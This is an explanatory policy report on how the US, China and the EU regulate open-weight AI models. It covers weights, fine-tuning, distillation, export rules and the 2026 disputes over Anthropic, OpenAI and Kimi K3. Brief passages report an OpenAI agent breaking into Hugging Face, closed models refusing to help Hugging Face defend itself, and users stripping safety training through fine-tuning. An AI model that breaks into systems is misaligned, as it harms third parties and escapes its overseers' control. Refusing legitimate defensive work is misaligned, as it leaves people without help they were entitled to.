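# Government Regulation of Open-Weight AI Models: Feasibility, Choice and Accountability

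## What are model weights, and what changes when they are published?

An open-weight AI model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. Weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine what a model produces in response to an input. Some developers keep the weights on private servers and sell access to the model. Others post them online, a practice Meta helped to popularise for language models when it released Llama in 2023. Governments now have to decide whether open-weight models need special requirements, such as stricter testing before release, or deserve exemptions from rules that bind other developers. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations, sets out both options without recommending either.

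A language model is a neural network, made up of layers of small computing units joined by connections. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* describes the weights as billions or trillions of numerical dials.

A training program sets the weights, so no engineer writes them by hand. The program feeds the network a stretch of text, has it predict what comes next, and measures the error. It then adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error. In symbols, a weight w becomes w − η·∂L/∂w, where L is the error, ∂L/∂w is the rate at which the error changes as w grows, and η is a small step size. The program repeats this over billions or trillions of examples.

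This main stage, pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Bengio and colleagues estimate that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. A second stage, post-training, refines the model with worked examples and rewards. Much of a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests comes from this second stage.

When training ends, the numbers stop changing and the developer saves them as a set of files. The files are large (the download for one Chinese model, Kimi K2 Thinking, exceeds 600 gigabytes, according to the newsletter Understanding AI), but they can be copied exactly, like any other files. A copy has all the abilities of the original, and making one takes nothing from the original's owner. Much of the difficulty of regulating weights arises because the numbers are very expensive to find, but copying them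 requires only some storage and an internet connection.

### Access through a service, and possession

People who use GPT or Claude don't have a copy of the model. They type into an app, or their software sends requests through an API, an interface that lets a program use a model someone else runs. The model runs on machines the developer controls, so the developer can monitor and refuse uses of the model, update it, and withdraw it. A developer that publishes the weights gives up most of its power to do each of these things.

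Developers can monitor how people use a model through an API because every request reaches their servers, where staff or software can log it, look for patterns of abuse and close an account. They receive nothing from someone who runs downloaded weights on a private machine. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) describes locally run models as hard or impossible to monitor, but also counts this as a benefit, since a hospital or a law firm may have good reasons to keep its data on site.

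Post-training teaches a model to refuse some requests, and that tendency is stored in the weights. Separate software can also screen the model's inputs and outputs. A download of the weights includes the trained tendency but not the screening software, and a user can remove the tendency by training the model further. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) adds that well-meaning users sometimes weaken the safety training by accident while adapting a model to a harmless purpose, and that standard tests often fail to flag the change.

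Some users benefit from the loss of this power. Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, asked closed frontier models for help when an OpenAI agent attacked it, but their safeguards led them to refuse. It then turned to GLM, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, as RedMonk's *How to Think About Open Weight Models* recounts.

When the provider of a closed model fixes a flaw, every customer gets the fix. The publisher of an open-weight model can post a corrected version, but nobody has to install it, and products that contain the old version keep its flaws. This also has a benefit, because a company or researcher that holds the weights can keep using exactly the same model next year.

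API access and published weights differ most in how easily a developer can withdraw the model. A developer can switch off an API in an afternoon. Websites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can take down published weights, which Bengio and colleagues consider a significant barrier for casual wrongdoers, but this doesn't remove copies that people have already saved or posted elsewhere. Publishing weights is therefore irreversible, whereas a developer that withholds them can still publish them later. OpenAI withheld the full GPT-2 in 2019, citing worries about spam and offensive output, and published it nine months later.

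Many users of open-weight models rent them from a cloud company instead of downloading them. Amazon's Bedrock service offers models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, according to Anews' *Amazon unveils open-weight Ergo AI model, faster inference chip* (2026). Amazon, unlike the Chinese developers, can monitor how these models are used, refuse requests, and update or withdraw the models, at least for its own customers. Publication therefore gives control of each copy to whoever runs it, so it is a little misleading to say that publication destroys control. The operator may be a large company with lawyers and a compliance department or one person with a rack of graphics cards.

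### Open-weight and open source

Most open-weight models are not open source, though news reports often call them that. Open-source software comes with its source code and a licence that lets people use, change and redistribute it for any purpose. Open-weight releases typically lack one or more of the training data, the training code and an unrestricted licence. Meta's Llama models lacked all three, and came with restrictive terms and only the code needed to run them. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none supplied the information about training data asked for by the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source. Fully open models do exist. A Swiss public consortium, for example, trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and training code.

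Without the data and training code, outsiders can run and alter a model but cannot rebuild it or check what went into it, which makes it harder to trust. "We might not know what's in there," the Stanford computer scientist James Landay told Scientific American. The missing data and code matter much less for misuse, because the weights alone are enough to repurpose a model. Özcan and colleagues therefore treat access to the weights as what governance must address, whatever the release is called.

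Some publishers use standard permissive licences, such as Apache 2.0 or the MIT licence, which allow nearly everything, while others write their own. Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond DeepSeek*, report that Chinese developers loosened their terms during 2025. DeepSeek, for example, limited redistribution and large-scale commercial use of V3, but released R1 a month later under the MIT licence. The trend was less clear in 2026. Moonshot put a stricter licence on Kimi K3 than on K2. Alibaba released a 27-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3.8 under Apache but kept commercial restrictions on the far larger version. Tencent published a 770-billion-parameter model under Apache in August and a successor of the same size under its own licence in November, according to the machine-learning writer Raschka, in *LLM Architecture Gallery*.

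A licence may do little to control how people use model weights once they are published. Meta's terms prohibited military use, but Chinese military researchers allegedly used its models anyway. More fundamentally, RedMonk points out that open-source licences rely on copyright, and that no settled law establishes that copyright covers weights.

### Fine-tuning and distillation

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model. The original developer has already done the broad training, so fine-tuning needs comparatively little data and computing power. Some methods need even less computing power. Low-rank adaptation, for example, leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of extra numbers that are added to them. In September 2026 the hosting company Fireworks retrained Kimi K3 to reason more briefly, and in November the American group Nous Research released its own fine-tuned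 version of Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *Hugging Face报告* (2026), relays a count of more than 170,000 models derived from Qwen alone.

Some models can be fine-tuned by people who don't have the weights. OpenAI, for example, has let customers fine-tune GPT-5 through its API, but the work runs on OpenAI's machines, and the company can refuse a job.

In distillation, a developer puts a very large number of questions to one model, the "teacher", and trains another, the "student", on the answers. Companies routinely do this with their own models. Google distils its small Gemma models from Gemini, and DeepSeek made reduced versions of R1, one of them small enough to run on a personal computer. Because the technique requires only the teacher's answers and not its weights, anyone with an account can try it on a competitor's closed model. Doing so usually breaches the provider's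 terms of service, and American accusations of such distillation, which RedMonk judged unsubstantiated, contributed to the dispute over Kimi K3 in the summer of 2026. This is a problem for regulators because keeping weights secret protects the exact numbers but only partly protects the abilities they encode.

### Who publishes weights in late 2026

The publishers include start-ups, chip makers and some of the largest companies in the world. The table gives one recent model for each main publisher. Most dates come from Raschka, but those for Z.ai and Alibaba come from Interconnects' *Artifacts Hub* and 凤凰网. The Meta and Mistral model names come from Amazon (2026), which compared its new model, Ergo, with its open-weight rivals on 1 December. Their dates are those of the two firms' large October releases in Raschka's gallery.

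| Publisher | Country | Model | Release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | China | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 4 November 2026 |
| Tencent | China | Hy4 | 20 November 2026 |
| Z.ai | China | GLM-5.3 | 4 September 2026 |
| Alibaba | China | Qwen3.8-27B | August 2026 |
| DeepSeek | China | DeepSeek V4 | by May 2026 |
| Amazon | United States | Ergo | 1 December 2026 |
| Thinking Machines | United States | Inkling 2 Mini | 20 November 2026 |
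| Meta | United States | Muse Spark Open | 15 October 2026 |
| NVIDIA | United States | a vision-language model based on Nemotron 3 Super | 15 October 2026 |
| Google | United States | Gemma 4 | by May 2026 |
| OpenAI | United States | gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 |
| Mistral | France | Mistral Large 4 | 29 October 2026 |

The list leaves out models that Meituan, MiniMax and Germany's Aleph Alpha released in October or early November. Some companies release both open and closed models. Google and OpenAI appear in the table, but both reserve their most capable systems for their own services. OpenAI has changed course more than once. It eventually published GPT-2, kept GPT-3 closed in 2020 and returned to open weights with gpt-oss in 2025.

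### Four acts a rule can address

"Banning open models" can refer to several different policies. A government can regulate training a model, publishing its weights, hosting or transferring copies, or using the model, and each kind of rule binds different people.

A rule on training takes effect before there are model weights to publish. For example, the export controls that the United States imposed in October 2022 restrict Chinese laboratories' access to the most powerful chips for training language models, whether or not a laboratory plans to release the model.

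A rule on publication binds the developer at the moment of release. Özcan and colleagues propose one that would let a developer publish the weights of an advanced model only after a rigorous risk assessment and credible evidence that the developer can mitigate the dangers. Such a rule has to work the first time because a release cannot be undone.

Hosting and transferring models involves intermediaries, mainly the websites that store them and the cloud companies that run them. Platforms can already use their own terms of service to remove models modified for harmful purposes. A statute could require them to remove such models.

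Restrictions on use apply to the people and organisations that use a model, and include limits on who may host published weights or buy services built on them. In November 2026 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended restricting new deployments of Chinese open-weight models in critical infrastructure, national security systems and other sensitive applications unless independently evaluated safeguards are in place. Such a measure would restrict use without removing the published files.

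These distinctions determine whom a law can reach. An American rule on publication would bind Amazon and Meta but do little about a release by Moonshot in China. An American rule on use would cover all three companies' customers in the United States, but not their customers elsewhere.

Regulating open weights raises three questions. Can a government restrict weights at all, when they are easy to copy and no one can recall the copies? Does the technology make open release inevitable, or do companies and states choose it? If they choose it, who is accountable for the consequences?

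## What has the United States government done about open weights?

By December 2026, the federal government had not stopped any developer from publishing model weights. It had studied the idea, forced two closed models offline for less than three weeks, and ordered civilian agencies to remove one Chinese developer's products from their systems. Officials considered going much further, and many of the year's headlines were about proposals that never got past discussion.

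### The study, the export rule and the Action Plan

In October 2023 President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI that asked the Commerce Department to study the risks and benefits of publishing the weights of "dual-use foundation models". The order used this term for general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters (roughly, weights) that people could use for seriously dangerous tasks, such as designing biological weapons. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce agency that advises the president on telecommunications policy, collected public comments and reported in July 2024.

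NTIA considered restricting weights, monitoring them, and accepting or even promoting openness. *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models*, its chapter on these options, lists several restrictions short of a ban. The government could control exports of weights, license the firms that receive them, or review a model's licence before release. It could also require staged release, in which a developer gradually gives more users access and checks for harm along the way.

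NTIA saw that restrictions might keep models trained on biological data away from would-be weapon makers and slow rival states that build on American work. But it also saw that if other countries kept publishing comparable models, the risks would persist whatever the United States did. Restrictions could also drive investment and talent abroad and make safety research harder. A size threshold could miss some harms, too. People make sexual images of children with image models of well under 10 billion parameters, which are too small to fall within the order's definition.

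In 2024, NTIA found too little evidence either to justify restricting open weights or to rule out restrictions for good. It therefore recommended monitoring, in which the government would gather evidence, compare it with thresholds, and keep the option of restricting weights if a model crossed them. Monitoring would require the government to have expert staff and companies to hand over information they would rather keep. The objection that American restrictions would not bind developers in other countries has become much stronger since then. When NTIA reported, the most capable open-weight model came from Meta, but by late 2026 the best ones came from Chinese laboratories.

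In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule mostly covered chip exports, but it also required a licence to export the weights of the most powerful closed models, those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. It exempted published weights, as well as any closed model weaker than the best open-weight one, since there is little point in restricting a model when people can download one at least as good. Each improvement in the best open-weight model could therefore have exempted more closed models.

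The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, two days before companies would have had to comply with most of its requirements. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Mayer Brown, describes the result as a policy of non-enforcement. President Donald Trump had already revoked Biden's executive order in January.

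In its AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, the White House supported open models outright. It left the choice between open and closed release to developers and promised them a supportive environment, partly because it hoped American open models would become a global standard for business and research. The plan's measures were modest and included easier access to computing power for start-ups and academics, and help for small businesses that wanted to adopt open models.

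### The June 2026 limits on closed models

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI and cybersecurity that set up a voluntary process for developers to show a model to the government before release. Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* points out that in the order Trump expressly disclaimed any authority to create licensing or preclearance requirements for AI models. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement on one company.

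On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, a notice to a single firm that it needs a licence for particular exports. The letter covered Mythos 5 and Fable 5, then Anthropic's most capable models. Under the letter, any access by a foreign national counted as an export, even access by an Anthropic employee in the United States. Anthropic had no quick way to screen its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everybody.

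According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick acted after Amazon warned of a "jailbreak", a way around the models' safeguards, and the administration felt that Anthropic had not taken the warning seriously. But Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. with no details of the security concern. The company said it had seen only a narrow technique that found minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could find without a jailbreak.

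On 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5, but reserved the right to change it at any time. He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, as CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* reported. In return, according to DW, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks and to cooperate with the government. By then one of Anthropic's customers had sued, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its authority.

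Two White House offices asked OpenAI, but did not order it, to restrict the launch of GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first time the government had made such a request of an American AI company before a release. OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it gave about 20 government-approved companies access to the model. According to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026), OpenAI also complained publicly that such a process keeps the best tools from the people who need them, including those who defend computer systems. A general release followed in July.

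None of this directly involved open weights, but it showed how much the government's power depends on who holds the weights. Lutnick's letter took effect within hours because Anthropic could turn the models off. If Anthropic had already published the weights, it could have closed its own service but couldn't have stopped others from running their copies.

The limits also made open models more attractive to some customers. An AFP story in Dawn quoted Haitham Mengad, co-founder of an AI music start-up, who had lost access to Fable and called the episode "a powerful moment" for seeing open source as an alternative. The story also reported that the combined share of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, fell from 55% to 33% between January and June. It is unclear how much the June limits contributed, because the decline is measured over half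 a year and closed models were getting more expensive throughout.

### Kimi K3 and the threat of sanctions

On 16 July the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 and said it would publish the weights on 27 July. K3 beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest version of OpenAI's new model, in blind tests of front-end coding (writing the visible part of a website or app). It also ranked above Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in a broader comparison of text answers and cost roughly 40% less. These figures come from Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation*.

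The Sacks in that title is David Sacks, an investor who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers. He took K3 as proof that the United States was holding itself back with efforts to pre-approve models, since the rest of the world would not follow American rules. About five weeks earlier, Anthropic had proposed roughly the opposite, a standing government power to block frontier models that fail independent safety tests. Sacks was right that no American approval process would have bound Moonshot, but whether American developers should face one depends on how dangerous their own models are.

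The US government had eleven days before Moonshot's weights were due and no direct way to stop their release, but it could act on the company's dealings with Americans. On 21 July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the administration would look into whether Chinese companies were stealing American intellectual property and could sanction them if they were. The next day, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, singled out Moonshot and the way it had developed its model. Formosa Deportiva's *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta warn against premature restrictions of open-weight models*, a copy of a CNBC story, reports both statements and adds that officials were considering whether to restrict access to Chinese models in the United States.

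The alleged theft was distillation, which Kratsios had already accused China of doing on an "industrial scale" in April. In September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued a joint warning naming Moonshot, DeepSeek, Alibaba and three other companies, and judged that the Chinese government probably knew what the companies were doing. This complaint has little to do with open weights as such, since sanctions for distillation would make just as much sense against a company that copied an American model and kept the result closed.

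The talk of restrictions had produced little by the autumn. Moonshot published the weights, and American companies remained free to use them. In November Reuters, in The Straits Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, reported that officials had stopped short of restricting or punishing Chinese AI companies. (This is slightly too strong, given the order against DeepSeek described below.)

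### The open letter and Amodei's reply

The possibility of a ban alarmed American companies that use or sell services around open models. More than 200 start-ups wrote to Kratsios and Lutnick on 22 July to oppose one. Two days later Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and about two dozen others released an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026). Google and OpenAI held back at first, then signed that weekend. By 3 August the letter had more than 270 signatories, according to *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits* (EconoTimes, 2026).

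Anthropic did not sign. Sacks and others accused the company of using safety as an excuse to protect its closed models from competition, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. Amodei, the chief executive, responded on 27 July in a post on Anthropic's website. The table compares what the signatories and Amodei wanted from the government.

| Issue | Open letter | Amodei's reply |
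|---|---|---|
| Restrictions on open weights | No premature restrictions that stifle competition or drive innovation overseas | No ban on open weights as a category |
| Safety testing | No request for mandatory tests; protections should follow demonstrated harms | Mandatory tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, before release |
| Distillation | Targeted legal and commercial remedies for unlawful copying; ordinary distillation left alone | A crackdown on industrial-scale operations |
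| Computing power | Wider access for start-ups and researchers | No powerful chips or chipmaking equipment for China, and action against smuggling |
| Public investment | Shared datasets, tools and evaluation frameworks | No request |

Despite their dispute, neither side wants a ban, and Amodei wrote that he and the signatories take the same approach to distillation. He also thinks a ban on Chinese models would not stop people from using them for cyberattacks or biological attacks, because the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He most fears an authoritarian state having the most powerful AI, and such a state could train a model in secret and give it directly to its army without publishing it.

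Amodei considers chips more important for this reason. He argues that China makes too few advanced chips to surpass American models without American hardware, and that its companies partly make up for the shortage through distillation. On this view, controls on chips and distillation would slow the best Chinese models whether or not their developers publish them. Nvidia, which sells the chips, was one of the letter's main backers. The signatories asked for more computing power at home but did not mention chip exports.

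Amodei and the signatories disagree mainly about testing. Amodei wants models tested for cyber and biological risks and for alignment, which roughly means whether a model behaves as its developers intend. He would exempt less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities. Combined with Anthropic's earlier proposal to let the government block models that fail, this would restrict the release of the most capable open models, though not because they are open. The signatories accept that developers can't control weights once they are released, but they think openness may make AI safer by letting more people find and fix problems. Amodei doubts that openness favours defenders over attackers and wants to settle the question by testing.

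Amodei admits that testing would have to be global to work and China would have to take part. He thinks this may be possible for biological weapons, which threaten China too. His answer to Sacks's objection therefore depended on diplomacy that had yet to happen.

Both sides of this argument had money at stake. Anthropic sells access to closed models, while many of the signatories sell chips, cloud services or tools for running open ones. DoorDash, which signed the letter, was using Chinese models and was part of a congressional investigation into the practice.

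### After July: one order, one exemption and several ideas

On 24 July, the same day as the open letter, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) signed an order against DeepSeek, a Chinese open-weight developer. The order became public only in October. According to ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products*, civilian agencies must stop buying from DeepSeek and remove its products, along with other companies' tools based on them, unless they obtain an exception. The order does not cover national security systems. Some agencies, including the Navy, and states such as New York and Virginia already had their own bans.

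This restriction applies only to the government's own use of the models, not to use by private companies. Several of the department's reasons concern DeepSeek's service rather than its weights. For example, DHS objected that DeepSeek stores data on servers in China, but an agency that ran the weights on its own machines would not be sending data there. DHS's warning that the models might contain malware does apply to downloaded weights.

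The government has not been very consistent. Reuters reported in September that a federal website was using an Alibaba model to help people search proposed regulations, even though the FBI had accused the company of copying Anthropic's technology.

Meanwhile, the White House was working out the voluntary review that Trump had ordered in June. Officials met technology companies on 4 August to go over a draft. Three people familiar with the policy then told POLITICO that the review would not apply to open-weight models (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*). The White House had not yet published the framework, so the evidence for the exemption comes from these anonymous sources.

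Exempting open models is odd if the worry is danger, because a review before release matters most for models that nobody can recall. The reported plan was to focus on the top American models, which open models did not yet match. A capability threshold would have kept that focus by exempting weak models, open or closed, and would have covered any open model that caught up. The practical argument for the exemption is that Moonshot was very unlikely to volunteer for an American review, so including open models would mostly have burdened American publishers, whom the Action Plan had promised to support.

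As far as is publicly known, other ideas went no further than discussion. In July Bloomberg reported that the administration was considering an independent regulator for frontier models, similar to the industry-funded body that oversees American stockbrokers. In November three people told Reuters about a plan to make companies disclose that they use Chinese models. Airbnb, for instance, would have to state on its website that its customer service agent runs on Alibaba's Qwen. The aim was to discourage such use through embarrassment, without new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing. It was unclear whether the plan had much support inside the administration or would become a formal rule.

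The Commerce Department acted on training by issuing an interim rule on 16 November against a loophole that had let Chinese developers rent computing power on restricted chips in overseas data centres. But by May it had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, including Tencent and Alibaba, which both publish open-weight models. None of the chips had shipped by then, and Nvidia later halted shipments of the H200, its main chip available to approved Chinese customers. These figures come from *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

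### Congress

On 20 November two House committee chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, published the results of a seven-month investigation into American companies' use of Chinese models. They made 12 recommendations, and Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* lists the main ones. These would bar Chinese models from federal systems and federal contract work, remove them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, and stop federal cybersecurity grants from paying for them. None of these measures had become law by December.

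The investigators had good evidence that Chinese models are popular. In August, 60% of American requests on OpenRouter, measured in tokens (the small units of text that models process), went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token. Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, told the committees that they choose models on performance, cost, speed and flexibility. OpenRouter is only one service, and its customers may be unusually willing to try different models, but its figures also leave out everyone who runs a model privately.

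The evidence of harm was much weaker. The committees did not establish that Chinese models had led to a cyberattack or a leak at any of the three companies. They warned that ordinary security tests might miss problems, but Uren (2026) objects in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* that this could be said of any AI system. He notes that DoorDash already treats the models' outputs as untrusted and checks that nobody has tampered with the files.

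Garbarino and Moolenaar proposed a national initiative to build American open-weight models, complaining that the United States lacked a competitive one. According to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*, the initiative would combine public computing power, shared evaluation facilities and lawful access to American frontier models for training. Their restrictions depend on where a model comes from, which can be hard to tell. Cursor's Composer 2, for example, is a proprietary American product, but Anysphere built it on Kimi K2.5. The chairmen therefore want an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models and components inside a system.

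The investigation may have changed behaviour without any new law. Cursor told the committees that it would explore phasing out Chinese models because of "geopolitical risk".

Some earlier bills would have gone further. The ENFORCE Act, introduced in 2024, would have given the Commerce Department explicit power to control exports of AI systems. A House committee approved it, but it lapsed when that Congress ended. In January 2025, shortly after DeepSeek released R1, Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill to ban imports of AI technology from China, with prison terms of up to 20 years. Read literally, it could have made downloading DeepSeek's weights a crime. It has not become law. The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, proposed in April 2026, targets distillation. According to The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*, it would have the government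 identify Chinese and Russian entities that improperly copy American models and consider sanctioning them.

Most of the other AI bills of 2026 concern frontier models in general. The most prominent began as a 269-page draft that Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released on 4 June. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), the draft's safety rules would apply to companies that have trained the most powerful models and have annual revenue above $500 million. These companies would have to publish a safety plan, admit independent auditors every six months, and disclose the results of risk assessments before releasing a new model. Fines could reach $1 million per violation per day. In return, the draft would bar states for three years from regulating how developers build models.

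These duties depend on a company's size and its models' power, so large companies would face them and most start-ups wouldn't, whether or not they published weights. A disclosure duty doesn't prevent release, so a company could assess a model, report that it was dangerous and publish the weights anyway, unless another law prohibited it.

The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced on 23 July after OpenAI's agent broke into Hugging Face, could be much harder on open models than closed ones. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, describe a group of bills that includes a requirement that the most powerful systems can be shut down. If Congress applied that requirement to every copy of a model, including those on other people's machines, it would in effect ban publishing the weights, perhaps without meaning to.

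None of these frontier bills was close to passing. The safety part of the Obernolte–Trahan draft became the FRONTIER Act, which went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee in July. Eleven other bills carrying most of the package cleared the House Science Committee that month, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Obernolte hoped to combine the pieces for a vote in December. Chip controls had a better chance of passing because leaders of both parties in the House supported adding them to the annual defence bill.

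Bills that have not passed will lapse when the new Congress meets in January 2027. Democrats won both chambers in November, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act and may go ahead without Obernolte. According to Politico, her version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one, require more reporting of safety incidents, and add disclosure and audits where AI systems help build new models. None of these reported changes is specific to open weights.

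## How do China and the European Union treat open weights?

China has more direct power over the best open-weight models than any other country, since Moonshot, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai are all Chinese. In October 2026 its government proposed export licences for the weights of the most powerful models, but it was still letting companies publish them in November. The European Union doesn't require permission to publish weights, and it excuses open models from some paperwork unless they are powerful enough to count as a systemic risk.

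### Two aims in Chinese policy

On 17 July, the day after Moonshot launched Kimi K3, President Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that "we must … encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". His next point was the need to "ensure security and controllability", and he closed by asking for better measures against loss of control. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, thinks some observers overlooked these later remarks when they took the speech as a full endorsement of open weights. The wording about open source also goes back to a 2017 government plan, written before large language models existed. In Webster's view, the government wants both openness and control and has not yet decided how to balance them.

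Webster assumes that Beijing could stop a Chinese company from publishing weights, and infers that officials found the risks of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 acceptable. He doubts that fear of dissidents will change their minds, because anyone trying to reach a large Chinese audience online must get through identity checks and surveillance, whether or not they use AI. He thinks cyberattacks on Chinese interests are a more plausible reason for officials to reconsider.

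Officials were already discussing limits before Xi spoke. Early in July, Reuters reported that the Ministry of Commerce had led meetings with Alibaba, ByteDance, Z.ai and others about restricting foreign access to the most advanced models, both closed and open. The report relied on three unnamed people, two of whom said that officials were still discussing the scope of the limits, which might cover only future models. Reuters added that it was unclear when, or whether, the limits would take effect. *Is China about to constrain open AI models?*, a post in Webster's newsletter Transpacifica, called the reported meetings a sensible first step towards a restriction but far from conclusive.

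### The draft export catalogue

On 16 October the Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed 40 additions to China's catalogue of technologies whose export is banned or requires a licence. Of the 23 additions that concern AI, six would ban exports and 17 would require a licence. China used the catalogue for leverage in 2020, when it added recommendation algorithms after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold the American business, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026).

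One of the new licence requirements covers the "core technology" of large models. This includes the weights, important checkpoints (versions saved during training), source code, architecture, and methods for speeding up training or use. It would apply to a model that meets any one of three criteria:

- its training took at least 10^26 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs;
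- it has at least two trillion parameters;
- it ranks in the world's top ten.

The Straits Times story suggests that the size test applies only to models trained on "important data", a legal category for information whose leak could harm national security, the economy or public safety. Three closer readings of the draft instead treat the three criteria as alternatives: Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) and *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026) by the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal. The Beijing lawyers describe the rule on important data as a separate entry with its own exceptions, so a model trained without any such data could still need a licence because of its size.

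No released Chinese model had reached the computing threshold of 10^26 operations by 20 October, according to estimates by the research group Epoch AI that ChinaTalk cites. The largest had used about 2×10^25. Chinese companies are short of chips, and they reduce the computing they need with "mixture of experts" designs, in which a model uses only a small part of its network for each token.

The parameter threshold counts the whole network, so it suits these designs better. Epoch counted four Chinese models with more than two trillion parameters, including Kimi K3 and two versions of Qwen 3.8. Many more may soon pass that size. Z.ai designed its delayed GLM-5.5 with roughly three trillion parameters, and Alibaba plans models with five to ten trillion. But developers choose a model's size and could stay just under the threshold. Size is also an imperfect guide to ability. Z.ai says GLM-5.4,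 built on a 750-billion-parameter model, performs as well as models three or four times as large, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

The top-ten test could reach much further. ChinaTalk quotes a note in the draft that counts rankings by overall performance, specialised abilities, usage, safety or training efficiency, and names no official ranking body. Fairly modest models could qualify on usage alone. 聯合新聞網's *前九榜單剩輝達一家美廠！陸大模型周調用量達美國14倍 連13周超美* reported that the five most used models on OpenRouter in the last full week of July were all Chinese, and that DeepSeek V4 Flash, a smaller and cheaper version of V4, came second. A top ten always contains ten models, whatever they can do, so this test measures competitive position more than danger.

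That fits ChinaTalk's reading that the rules for frontier models mainly protect intellectual property. The Ministry of Commerce gave two other aims for the AI entries, which were to keep the technology controllable and away from "malicious entities" and to encourage open source. The second aim is why the draft contains several exceptions.

A Chinese company can let foreigners use a restricted model through an API, an app or a website without an export licence. The Ministry of Commerce explained in published answers, reproduced in IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026), that the test is whether restricted technology moves out of China. Someone who sends a question to a server in China receives an answer but not the model. (The American order against Anthropic in June counted any use by a foreigner as an export.) The ministry also excluded "lightweight" versions that run on a user's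 own device, without defining them. Installing a restricted model on a server abroad would count as an export even if the Chinese company owned the server, though in that case it could get an automatic licence.

### Why publishing weights can count as an export

Chinese law defines a technology export as a transfer of technology out of China through trade, investment or economic and technical cooperation. This includes licences to use a technology as well as sales, according to Mondaq's *全球监管变局下中国科技企业出海合规*. Under this definition, according to Jincheng Tongda & Neal, a company that gives its weights to a foreign customer has exported technology even if it keeps the intellectual property, because the customer can now run the model independently.

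Publishing weights does the same for everyone at once, because the files become available abroad and the accompanying licence permits foreigners to use them. A free upload is less obviously "trade, investment or cooperation", since it has no contract and no known recipient. But the ministry listed open-sourcing among the exports that would qualify for an automatic licence, which would be unnecessary if open-sourcing were not an export. The draft's registration form also includes a question about exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk suspects is meant for open-source releases.

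The draft exempts technology already in the public domain, including technology released as open source. Together, these provisions seem to require a developer to get a licence the first time it publishes the weights of a restricted model, after which anyone may pass on copies. K3 and the other models already published would not need a licence.

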